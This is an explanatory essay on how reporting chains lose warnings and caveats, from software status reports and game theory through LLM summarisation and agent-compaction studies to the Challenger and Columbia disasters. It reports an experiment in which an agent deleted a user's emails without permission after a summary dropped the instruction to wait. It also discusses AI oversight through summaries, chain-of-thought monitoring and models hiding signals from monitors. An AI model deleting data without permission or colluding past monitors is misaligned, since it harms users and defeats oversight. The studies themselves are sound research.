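The best-known figures on bias in working reports come from software, where project managers typically tell executives whether a project is on schedule and within budget, often with a green, amber or red light. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* and found bias in 60% of status reports. About 40% of reports made the project look better than the manager believed it to be, and about 20% made it look worse. Managers might make a project look worse to get more staff or to leave themselves some slack.

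A manager can also be honestly mistaken about his project. Snow and his colleagues modeled both bias and honest error, and estimated that only 10 to 15% of the biased reports were accurate. Those reports were accurate only because a pessimistic bias happened to cancel a manager's mistaken optimism. The estimate depends on the model and on the managers' own accounts of their reporting, so it is much less certain than its narrow range suggests. The survey also found no significant difference in bias between high-risk and low-risk projects, so it gives executives no reason to trust reports on high-risk projects more.

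These figures cover only the first report. Suppose a project's status light passes through four layers, and each layer has a 40% chance of improving it by one colour and otherwise leaves it alone. A red project then reaches the board as green 52% of the time. Each person who changed the light moved it only one step, from red to amber or from amber to green, and could probably defend that as a matter of judgement.

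*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil and three colleagues, 2014) warns that putting a powerful senior executive in charge of a project can increase misreporting, and that executives often ignore bad news. A manager who has seen bad news ignored has less reason to report the next problem, since he would take a risk and nothing would change.

### When the writer wants a different decision

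If a reader knows that every depot understates its defects by exactly 10%, she can correct the figure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why she often can't correct for a self-interested writer in the same way. The paper studies a writer who knows a fact and a reader who will act on his message but cannot check it. The two want different actions, and both know how large the difference is.

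Suppose a depot needs some amount between nothing and £1 million for repairs, with every amount equally likely. The board wants to pay exactly what the depot needs, and the manager wants £100,000 more than that. For each of them, the harm from a payment grows with the square of its distance from the amount they want. If the board took the manager's figure at face value, he would add £100,000 to the true amount. If the board then subtracted £100,000, he would add £200,000. No correction would reliably give the board the true amount, because the manager would choose his figure with the correction in mind.

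The board can still believe the manager if his reports are vague. Suppose he may report only "low" or "high", and the board takes "low" to mean he needs less than £300,000 and "high" to mean he needs more. The board pays the average of each range, which is £150,000 for "low" and £650,000 for "high". A manager who needs exactly £300,000 wants £400,000, which is halfway between the two payments, so he doesn't mind which he gets. If he needs less, he prefers the low payment, and if he needs more, he prefers the high one, so he has no reason to lie.

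The same reasoning gives the largest possible number of grades. Let b be the gap between what the two want, as a share of the whole range. At each boundary the manager has to be indifferent between the two payments on either side, and this makes each grade wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest of N grades has width w, the widths add up to

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be positive, N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a gap of £10,000 there can be at most seven grades, and with £100,000 at most two. From £250,000 upward there is only one, so the board learns nothing from the manager's message.

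A vague report may therefore be the most that a depot manager can credibly give. Demanding more precise figures won't give the board more information unless it can also check them or bring the manager's interests closer to its own. The model has many equilibria, including one in which the board ignores every message, and the theory doesn't guarantee that people will reach the most informative one. The model also leaves out conscience, which would lead some managers to report the true figure anyway.

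### When an extra intermediary helps

Adding another person to the chain usually makes all this worse, but economists have found exceptions. An example in Roger Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991) shows how a report that sometimes gets lost can help both sides. His messenger was an unreliable carrier pigeon. In a railway version, a depot has either an emergency or a routine backlog, with equal probability, and the board can send an emergency crew, an ordinary crew or nobody. The table gives the benefit to the manager and then to the board.

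| | Emergency crew | Ordinary crew | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Routine backlog | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If every message arrives, the board can't believe the manager. A manager who admitted to a routine backlog would get no crew, so he claims an emergency. The board knows this, so it ignores his claims and always sends an ordinary crew, which gives it a payoff of 2.

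Now suppose that requests for an emergency crew go through an office that loses half of them at random. When a request arrives, the board sends the emergency crew. When none arrives, there is a one-in-three chance that an emergency request was lost, and the board sends an ordinary crew, which is as good as any other choice. A manager with a backlog prefers to stay silent, because silence gets him the ordinary crew he wants, which is worth 2 to him, while a false request would give him only 1.5 on average. A manager with an emergency sends the request. Because the board can now believe a request, its average benefit rises to 2.25.

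No railway should lose emergency calls on purpose. The example works because everyone knows exactly how often the office loses requests, and because an ordinary crew handles an emergency nearly as well as the right crew would. If an emergency meant a derailment, an ordinary crew would not do nearly as well.

In *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation* (2009), Maria Goltsman and three colleagues calculated how far any neutral intermediary could reduce the average squared error in the repair budget problem. The best intermediary receives the manager's report and sends the board a deliberately blurred version, using a rule that both sides know. This reduces the average squared error to b(1 − b)/3. The table compares this with the best direct report and gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

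| Gap between what the two want | Grades in the best direct report | Typical error, direct | Typical error, best neutral intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 | £57,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 | £126,000 |
| £100,000 | 2 | £176,000 | £173,000 |
| £250,000 | 1 | £289,000 | £250,000 |

When the manager and the board want nearly the same thing, even a perfect intermediary makes almost no difference. He is useful when the two want such different things that the board would learn nothing from a report sent straight from the manager, and even then he removes only about an eighth of the typical error.

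Real intermediaries have interests of their own. *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada, 2013) studies chains of them. If nobody randomises their messages, an intermediary can never improve what reaches the reader, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference. A distinction reaches the top only if everyone on the way is content to pass it on, so each person added to the chain can remove distinctions but not add any. If people do randomise, an interested intermediary can sometimes help, much as the unreliable office did. *Communication via a Strategic Mediator* (Maxim Ivanov, 2010) proves that an intermediary with suitable interests can do as well for the reader as the best neutral one.

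A board would probably struggle to use these exceptions, because it would have to know each manager's interests precisely and choose an intermediary to suit them, and everyone would then have to behave as the theory predicts. The result for intermediaries who don't randomise is easier to apply. A director can check, at each step in the chain, whether anyone would be worse off if a particular fact reached her. One such person is enough to keep the fact from her, unless she has another way to get at the record.

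## What language models drop when they summarise

Researchers have found that language models, which are programs trained to continue text, lose some kinds of fact much more often than others, as managers do, even though a model has no depot or promotion to protect. Researchers can measure these losses in more detail than those of a human layer because they can run one model on the same text hundreds of times, which they can't do with a clerk.

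### A hundred rewritings by one model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran relay chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps received the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each from every starting text.

One starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 facts that the researchers could track. On average, 8.8 of them were left at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of facts settled at around nine.

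| Kind of fact | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% |
| Name of the council | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| The council's vote | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations, hedges and claims by named people | Under 25% |

Hedges such as "likely to increase" were among the first things lost, and half were gone after one step. In the article, a councillor who opposed the plan warned of overruns, citing a parks project that had gone 40% over budget. A reader at the end of a chain would probably learn which city was spending the money, but not that anyone had doubts about the cost.

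Dropping a hedge makes a claim sound more certain, but the model also made assertive texts sound less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure, and had the results scored for assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. After 100 steps, the initially assertive texts averaged 4.54 and the initially tentative ones 4.29, so a reader could hardly tell whether the first writer had been guessing or sure. Losing certainty can do as much harm as losing doubt, for example when a metallurgist writes that a wheel will break and the directors read that it may.

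The summaries also dropped much of the disagreement in the original texts. When a text set out three views on data privacy, the final versions kept fewer than one of them on average, and only 59% still acknowledged that each approach had drawbacks. When a text contained four arguments about a policy, the more persuasive ones kept 25% of their content and the weaker ones 14%. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its content when it was the only argument in the text, but only 14% when it appeared with others. The researchers found no consistent political slant in what survived.

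Addressing the text to a person could also change its tone. One starting text was an anxious post about a change of job, and 96% of its versions still read as anxious after 100 steps. When the researchers then told the model to share the text with a human reader, only 27% read as anxious and 55% read as hopeful. The same step barely changed the number of facts in the library article. A worry could therefore survive a long chain of machine summaries but be lost when the model writes the final one for a director.

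These results come from one model given one instruction, which asked only for the important parts. No real reporting chain has 100 layers, though the early losses would affect a chain of four. Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed about 200 people per topic either the original or the relayed texts. Readers found the relayed texts more polished and credible but remembered the facts less well.

### How often a summary changes the decision

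*When Summaries Distort Decisions* tests how much the facts lost in a summary matter to a decision, which a count of those facts doesn't show. It measures how often a model's leading view of a company's shares flips when it reads another model's bullet-point summary instead of the full document. The deciding model reads each text three times and gives a probability to each view, and the researchers average the results. The model also rereads the full document, to show how often its view changes without a summary.

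The rereading matters because the deciding models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, don't always reach the same decision when they read the same document twice. The documents were 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large US companies in 2025. On rereading, the models changed their decision on 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. When they read summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, at 4 to 5% of the original length, they changed it on 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls, so most of these changes came from the summaries.

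Counting flips misses smaller shifts in the model's opinion. Suppose the model assigns 60% to bullish, 25% to neutral and 15% to bearish after reading the full document, but 45%, 40% and 15% after reading the summary. The leading view is still bullish, but the model is much less sure of it. The total variation distance measures this shift. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (15 + 15 + 0)/2 = 15 percentage points. The average shift was also 15 points for summaries of filings, compared with 5 points for rereading.

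Missing context explains part of the change. The researchers sorted the facts in each document into headlines, background and context, meaning the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts that show how to read a headline. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back to the summaries that had caused flips reversed 37% of the flips in filings. Adding the same number of background or random facts reversed only 16 to 19%, so the extra length alone can't explain the result. The gap was smaller for the calls, where context reversed 33% of flips and the other facts reversed 19 to 27%.

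An instruction to keep such context cut the flips to 21.2% for filings, still three times the rate for rereading. For calls, the rate fell only to 22.1%. Some models' summaries pushed the judgement towards bullish and others' towards bearish, so a firm that switches summarisers may start making different decisions about the same companies.

The deciders in this experiment were models, and people might react differently. A flip shows only that the summary and the full document led to different judgements. Nobody checked which judgement turned out to be right.

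### One dangerous line in a cheerful report

Overseers mostly want to know whether something is wrong. A small pilot experiment in 2026 tested whether language models keep that information when they summarise, using six invented status reports that each contained mostly good news and one dangerous fact. In one report, a team had moved a database to a new system, but the nightly backup still copied the old one, so the new data was not being backed up. The models recognised each danger as urgent when they saw only the line describing it.

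One model summarised each report, and a model was then given the summary and asked whether anything needed urgent attention. When the instruction was only to summarise, the answer identified the danger 38% of the time for summaries by GPT-4o mini and 62% of the time for summaries by GPT-4o. When the instruction also asked for anything that needed attention, the answer identified the danger 100% of the time for both. The plain summaries had room for the dangerous fact but included trivial details instead.

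The experimenter also had three of the reports rewritten four times, down to about 20 words.

| Summariser and instruction | Danger found after one rewriting | After four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 80% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini, risk-aware | 100% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, risk-aware | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o mini's failures were nearly all omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually kept the danger in its summaries, but with the backup report it sometimes added a false reassurance. In one run, the summary still stated that the backup was copying the old database, but the model that read it rated the problem as low urgency because the old database might still be running. That was irrelevant, since the new data had no backup either way. The error arose when the model interpreted the summary, so checking the summary alone would not have revealed it.

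The sample is too small for the percentages to mean much. Each report was run only three times in each condition, one person scored the answers, and every false reassurance came from the same report. Each rewriting also shortened the text, so the effect of an extra layer can't be separated from that of a tighter word limit. Since every report contained a danger, the pilot couldn't measure false alarms. A model told to flag whatever needs attention may find something to flag in every report, and directors will soon ignore warnings that appear on every page.

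### Instructions that disappear during compaction

An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or deleting files. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the history of a long job exceeds that limit. The software running the agent then has a model write a short summary of the work so far and replaces the history with it, a process called compaction. This happens many times on a long job, so the agent ends up working from a chain of summaries of its own activity.

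Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what happens to an agent's instructions when its work is repeatedly summarised. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not inspect. It had three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't submit anything derived from the original. The request for the summary note explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first note, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

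On average, notes were missing 2.73 of the three rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.6, which never lost all three at once. The average across models is misleading as a rate of loss, because one model loses nearly everything early while another keeps most of the rules for a long time. If every compaction dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did, the tenth note would be missing about 2.9 rules, not 1.93.

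These losses hardly showed in the agents' scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that compaction was harmless. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 performed about the same on the tasks whether compaction happened often or rarely. Salle and colleagues explain this by noting that the agent's work was in files it could reopen, whereas the rules had been only in the conversation.

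The pattern was similar when people gave the instructions. In 44 real sessions with coding agents, the researchers identified 269 instructions, and 81% survived the next compaction. A second judge from a different model family put the figure at about 75%. Most of the lost instructions were about conduct.

| Kind of instruction | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
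| How to work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |

The experiments don't show that lost rules made agents cheat. In the program-rebuilding test, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a note.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. Prompted by a report that an agent had deleted a user's emails, the researchers asked an agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions.

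The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the note had lost the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 where the note had kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction caused most of the harm, but not all. The 100 sessions came from only 20 starting points, each continued with five different messages, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

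Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions into long histories and found that only 17% survived summarisation on average, far below the 81% in the coding sessions. Much of the gap is probably due to the set-up. Some of the histories joined more than a hundred unrelated conversations, so the instruction had little to do with most of the text around it. The summarisers also varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the material. But when the researchers used instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no summariser kept more than 29%.

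More instructions survived when the history was shorter. In one set of material, about 90% survived when the history was a tenth as long. An agent that compacts more often has shorter histories to summarise, but its instructions must survive more summaries. If each compaction independently kept 90% of the instructions, about 35% would remain after ten.

Asking the summariser to preserve such instructions also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in the joined-up conversations. A similar request had worked almost perfectly in the pilot with the status reports, where the text was short and contained a single dangerous line. In the long histories, having a model extract the instructions into a separate list and attach that list to every note preserved more than 90% of them.

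### Notes written from notes

An agent can copy an instruction, but it may also need to pass on something it has only half worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how well agents can do this by building 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, a player sees dials, buttons and lamps and has to work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. An agent that knew nothing about the rules almost never won a game in one attempt, while an agent given a 300-character statement of them almost always did, so a note of that length could hold everything a player needed.

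Liu then compared two setups. In one, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each agent passed a 300-character note to the next. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent played about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

To find out why, Liu added two more versions. In one, each agent still received a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the full record of every earlier game. In the other, each new agent received the full record instead of a note. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten games where its loss was largest, averaged over the last four attempts.

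| Who plays next | What the player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent | A note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A new agent | A note | The record of all games so far | 3.47 |
| A new agent | The record of all games so far | – | 4.29 |
| The same agent | Everything it has seen | – | 4.24 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss of 2.59 points splits into three parts:

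4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

Changing the agent caused no loss. Cutting the record to 300 characters caused a loss of 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note caused a loss of 1.82, or 70% of the total. In each model's own ten worst games, writing notes from earlier notes accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Liu chose those games because the losses were large. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.64 points, and letting the writers read the full record recovered 0.39 of them.

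A railway clerk can lose a pattern in the same way. Suppose she updates a depot's summary each week from last week's summary and this week's notes. In the first week, one bad wheelset comes off a certain lathe. That seems unremarkable, so she leaves the lathe out. The same thing happens in the second and third weeks. Each omission is reasonable, but she never sees the notes on more than one of the wheelsets at a time, so she can't notice that all three came off the same lathe. She could notice it if she reread all the notes at the end of the month.

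Liu's notes fit this explanation. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a fact correctly in one note, it was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Errors were rare, but 60% of wrong facts were repeated in the next note and only 16% were corrected. The chain preserved most of the correct conclusions it had already reached but was bad at reaching new ones. There was almost no loss in games that a model could work out in one or two attempts.

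Changing the writer's instructions made little difference. Liu asked for revisions of the earlier note, or for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither came close to the effect of reading the full record. Longer notes helped more. With 1,500 characters, ordinary notes scored 3.83, slightly more than short notes written from the full record, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

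The games are artificial, and Liu has not published the code, so other researchers can't easily check the results. Keeping the record is also not enough on its own. Salle and colleagues gave agents a file containing their full history, which they could open after compaction. The file didn't improve any model's scores, and on one test GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.24 with it, compared with 0.38 without it. Liu showed the writer the record, whereas these agents had to decide when they needed it.

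### Whether a model can tell that its summary is insufficient

That decision is hard because the summary may give no hint of what it lacks. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that condenses "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". When someone later asks whether a snack is safe, nothing in the summary suggests that the answer is in the original conversation.

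In a test with 1,540 questions about long conversations, a system that answered from summaries alone was right 75.5% of the time, and one that always searched the full conversations was right 87.3% of the time. Of the summary-only system's 378 errors, 41% occurred because the information was missing from the summaries it had retrieved. Another 29% occurred because a summary was too general, for example with "her home country" in place of "Sweden".

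Zhu and colleagues then added a router, a small model that read the summaries and decided whether to answer from them or go back to the conversation. When going back would have helped, the router did so 45% of the time without special training and 72% of the time with it. Even the trained router therefore relied on an inadequate summary in more than a quarter of these cases.

Still, the router was useful. It answered about six in ten questions from summaries alone, and 88% of those answers were correct. The whole system was 85.1% accurate and read little more than half as much text as a system that always searched the conversations. When the router wrongly relied on a summary, the summary often had the right topic and words but lacked the particular name or number the question required. A director who looks for "wheels" on a board page and finds a line about them could likewise rely on that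 line when it lacks the necessary detail.

The paper gives two different counts of how often this happened. In one, the summary-only system got 378 questions wrong. The router relied on the summaries for 106 of them, and the summaries contained the answer for only 10 of those 106. In the other, the system made 431 errors, the router relied on the summaries for 191, and the answer was present for 43 of those 191. By either count, the summaries usually lacked the answer when the router relied on them, but this is partly because the counts include only questions that the summary-only system got wrong.

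### From a model's computation to the explanation on the screen

Overseers of AI systems often want to know why a model did something as well as what it did. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may see that text or only a version of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

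| What the overseer sees | What may have changed since the level before |
|---|---|
| The internal computation, in the form of the numbers inside the model | – |
| The raw reasoning text | It may leave out or misstate what produced the answer |
| The provider's summary of that text | It may lose hedges, false starts and self-corrections, or seem more coherent than the original |
| The explanation shown to the user | It may put clarity, company policy or persuasion ahead of accuracy |

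Li and colleagues tested only the first two levels, so their claims about the provider's summary and the user's explanation rest on argument rather than measurement. The relay experiments make it plausible that hedges are lost. That loss would matter because a model that revises its answer four times gives an overseer a reason to check it, but a summary may include only the final version.

The reasoning text is the raw record here and, like an inspector's note, it can omit things. Li and colleagues tested whether the text is connected to the model's computation by changing the model's internal activity along a direction associated with identifying a security flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. That suggests some connection, but it doesn't show that the text is complete or accurate.

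Even the full text may not help an overseer who can't judge it. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about the code's security, that model's answer and the correct answer. The three then voted as a jury on whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one of the models under review, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across the three models under review, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two human experts given the same material agreed moderately well, so it contained evidence that the jury failed to use.

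The raw text may also become harder to use. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It concludes that the current basis for overseeing AI, which includes this written reasoning, is likely to erode unless developers act to preserve it.

### Why overseers still need summaries

Despite these losses, nobody can oversee many agents without summaries. A single long run in the tests by Salle and colleagues produced several hundred thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 400,000 tokens, or roughly 300,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 hours. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would need 2,500 people reading eight hours a day. One person could read 50-word summaries of all 1,000 runs in less than three and a half hours.

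Even poor summaries can be much better than reading a few runs at random. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 runs contain something dangerous, and that a team has time to read ten runs in full each day. If it picks them at random, it will find one dangerous run every ten days on average. Suppose instead that summaries reveal the danger in 38% of the dangerous runs, as in the pilot's worst single-step result, and also raise 50 false alarms. If the team reads ten of the roughly 54 flagged runs each day, it will find about seven dangerous runs every ten days. The figures other than the 38% are invented, but the advantage would disappear only with several hundred false alarms a day.

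Some proposals for controlling AI agents also use summaries to make it harder for models to collude. A model trying to deceive its overseers might hide signals in its wording for another model that monitors it. A summary changes the wording, so fewer of those signals should get through.

The calculation assumes that the danger has some chance of appearing in every summary, but the compaction experiments give reason to doubt this. Suppose an agent deletes ten promotional emails after its notes have lost the user's instruction to wait. A summary written from those notes might read "deleted 10 promotional emails". The overseer would see an accurate account of a routine task, with no sign that the user had forbidden it. Rewording the summary wouldn't help, because the model writes it from notes that no longer contain the instruction. The team would find such a run only by comparing the agent's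 actions with the user's original messages, and if it read only flagged runs, it would have no reason to choose this one.

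## Three failures traced layer by layer

After a disaster, investigators collect every document in the chain and compare each one with the one before, which an overseer rarely has time to do. An analyst can use their files to trace a single fact. The analyst first writes the fact as one sentence, as the people closest to it first knew it, then reads the later reports in date order. For each report, the analyst notes whether it includes the sentence and the doubts attached to it, and whether its writer had read or heard the sentence. The first report without the sentence marks the layer where it was lost. Finally, the analyst checks whether the fact reached the final reader by another route. If it did, the gap in the chain can't explain the decision.

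### Cold O-rings in the reviews before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, blamed a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings, one behind the other, had failed to hold back hot gas. The fact to trace is that O-rings seal less well when they are cold.

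Information about the boosters had to pass through several layers. Morton Thiokol, the company that made them, reported to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and he reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

Flight 51-C, in January 1985, gave the first strong evidence. Its O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol's engineers concluded that low temperature had made this more likely. Over the next month, they and the Marshall managers presented the damage to a series of review boards, which the Commission lists in an appendix.

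| Date (February 1985) | Who met | Charts on the damage | Was cold mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Marshall's booster project | 26 | Yes |
| 12 | Marshall's shuttle projects office | 18 | Yes |
| 14 | Marshall's centre board | 1 | No detailed discussion |
| 21 | NASA headquarters | 2 | No |

The charts for headquarters called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". Redundancy meant that the second ring would hold if the first one failed, but NASA had officially stopped classing the joint as redundant in December 1982. The last layer omitted the cold, but it copied this error from the layers below. Thiokol's longer briefings had also called the second ring redundant, and several Marshall managers believed that it was, except when the parts fit badly.

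Later reviews mostly reduced O-ring damage to the phrase "within experience base". The phrase compares new damage with old damage, so each damaged flight could widen the range of damage that counted as normal. On 15 January 1986, at the last headquarters review before Challenger, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, reported "No 61-C Flight Anomalies". Flight 61-C had launched three days earlier, and the lower boards had met before anyone could inspect its boosters, which turned out to have damaged rings. If nobody had inspected them by the 15th either, a lack of inspection data had been reported as a lack of anomalies.

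Top managers could have learned this in other ways. In July 1985, after gas had damaged a second ring, Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters, then waived it for every flight that followed. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Five days before the Challenger launch, staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

But headquarters received a long briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985, and the Commission judged it detailed enough to require action before the next flight. The reporting chain therefore doesn't excuse everyone at the top. However, the briefing concluded that flying was safe, and its conclusions and recommendations mentioned cold only in a request for more tests.

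### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah argued by telephone with Marshall's managers for about two hours, and the company recommended not launching below 53°F. One Marshall manager said he was "appalled". Thiokol's managers then held a private meeting, where two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. The managers overruled them and sent a signed recommendation to launch. The table traces the warning through the testimony the Commission collected.

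| Who | What they knew | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Cold slows the seal, and no flight had been colder than 53°F | Don't launch below 53°F |
| Thiokol's managers | The same | Cold is a concern but the data are inconclusive, so launch |
| Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz | The first recommendation and its reversal | To Aldrich, news of the weather at sea and the ice. To Marshall's director, a concern that had been resolved |
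| Aldrich and Moore | Nothing of Thiokol's objection | Approval to launch |

Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. But he had also seen the signed recommendation, and he wasn't part of the chain that approved launches, so he told neither Aldrich nor Moore. He testified that he would have objected if he had known nearly all the engineers were against launching.

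Mulloy explained that the matter belonged to his level, broke no launch rule and had been resolved. He said his level dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. This is uncertainty absorption, since the conclusion went up the chain without the two-hour argument behind it.

The engineers also lacked a good summary of their own data. When Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't. That night, the managers compared temperatures only for flights that had damaged rings, and those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when you include the undamaged flights. The Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. These counts match its records for the joints between segments, the kind that failed.

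One of those 20 flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows whether its rings had damage. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them damaged. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 0.4%.

However, from February 1984 NASA tested these joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. Among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, six had damage, and the same calculation gives 1.1%. Both figures make the evidence look stronger than it was, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen by looking at the results. Even so, a few minutes' work would have given Boisjoly a number. NASA and Thiokol had the records, but neither had done the calculation.

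### Structural secrecy

The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for tending to contain serious problems and solve them internally. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers who knew of the hazard, or should have known, failed to inform senior officials. On this view, people in the middle of the chain suppressed a warning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar suspicion. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's report had seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". Her 1998 paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls a cost-benefit calculation amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it and leads to intentional wrongdoing or harm.

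Vaughan's research led her to reject that explanation for Challenger. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) gives a chapter to what she calls structural secrecy. She uses the term for the ways an organisation's ordinary structure, including its division of work and its reporting rules, keeps people from knowing or understanding a situation even when nobody means to hide it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary on a patient-safety website, describes knowledge dispersed into silos and a culture that explained away unwelcome test results, a tendency Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

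Mulloy's late-night call to Aldrich is a good test of the two views. If he was suppressing bad news, he left out the O-rings because mentioning them might have stopped the launch. On Vaughan's account, he followed the rules about what to pass on. He had to report the weather at sea because it was outside the written launch limits, but O-ring temperature had no written limit. The call fits her account fairly well, because he reported the rough seas even though they were also a reason to delay.

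Other evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. NASA's own rules required launch constraints to go to Aldrich's level, and Marshall didn't send this one. A reviewer of Vaughan's book accepted most of her case but objected that following the rules doesn't prove innocence, since people can use rules as cover. Reluctance to pass on bad news may also have played a part. Either way, Aldrich would have heard nothing about the O-rings, but the remedies differ. If Vaughan is right, replacing Mulloy with a more candid manager without changing the reporting rules might have made little difference.

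### Columbia and the 640-fold gap

Columbia's managers had about two weeks to hear a warning, compared with one night for Challenger's. Shortly after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its findings in August 2003.

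The fact to trace here is that there was no test data for foam this big. Engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which other engineers had calibrated with small projectiles. The last line of one of their slides gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the test. The real piece was about 31 litres, 640 times as large as the test piece, which was slightly bigger than a golf ball. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which meant that the model tended to overstate damage to the heat-resistant tiles.

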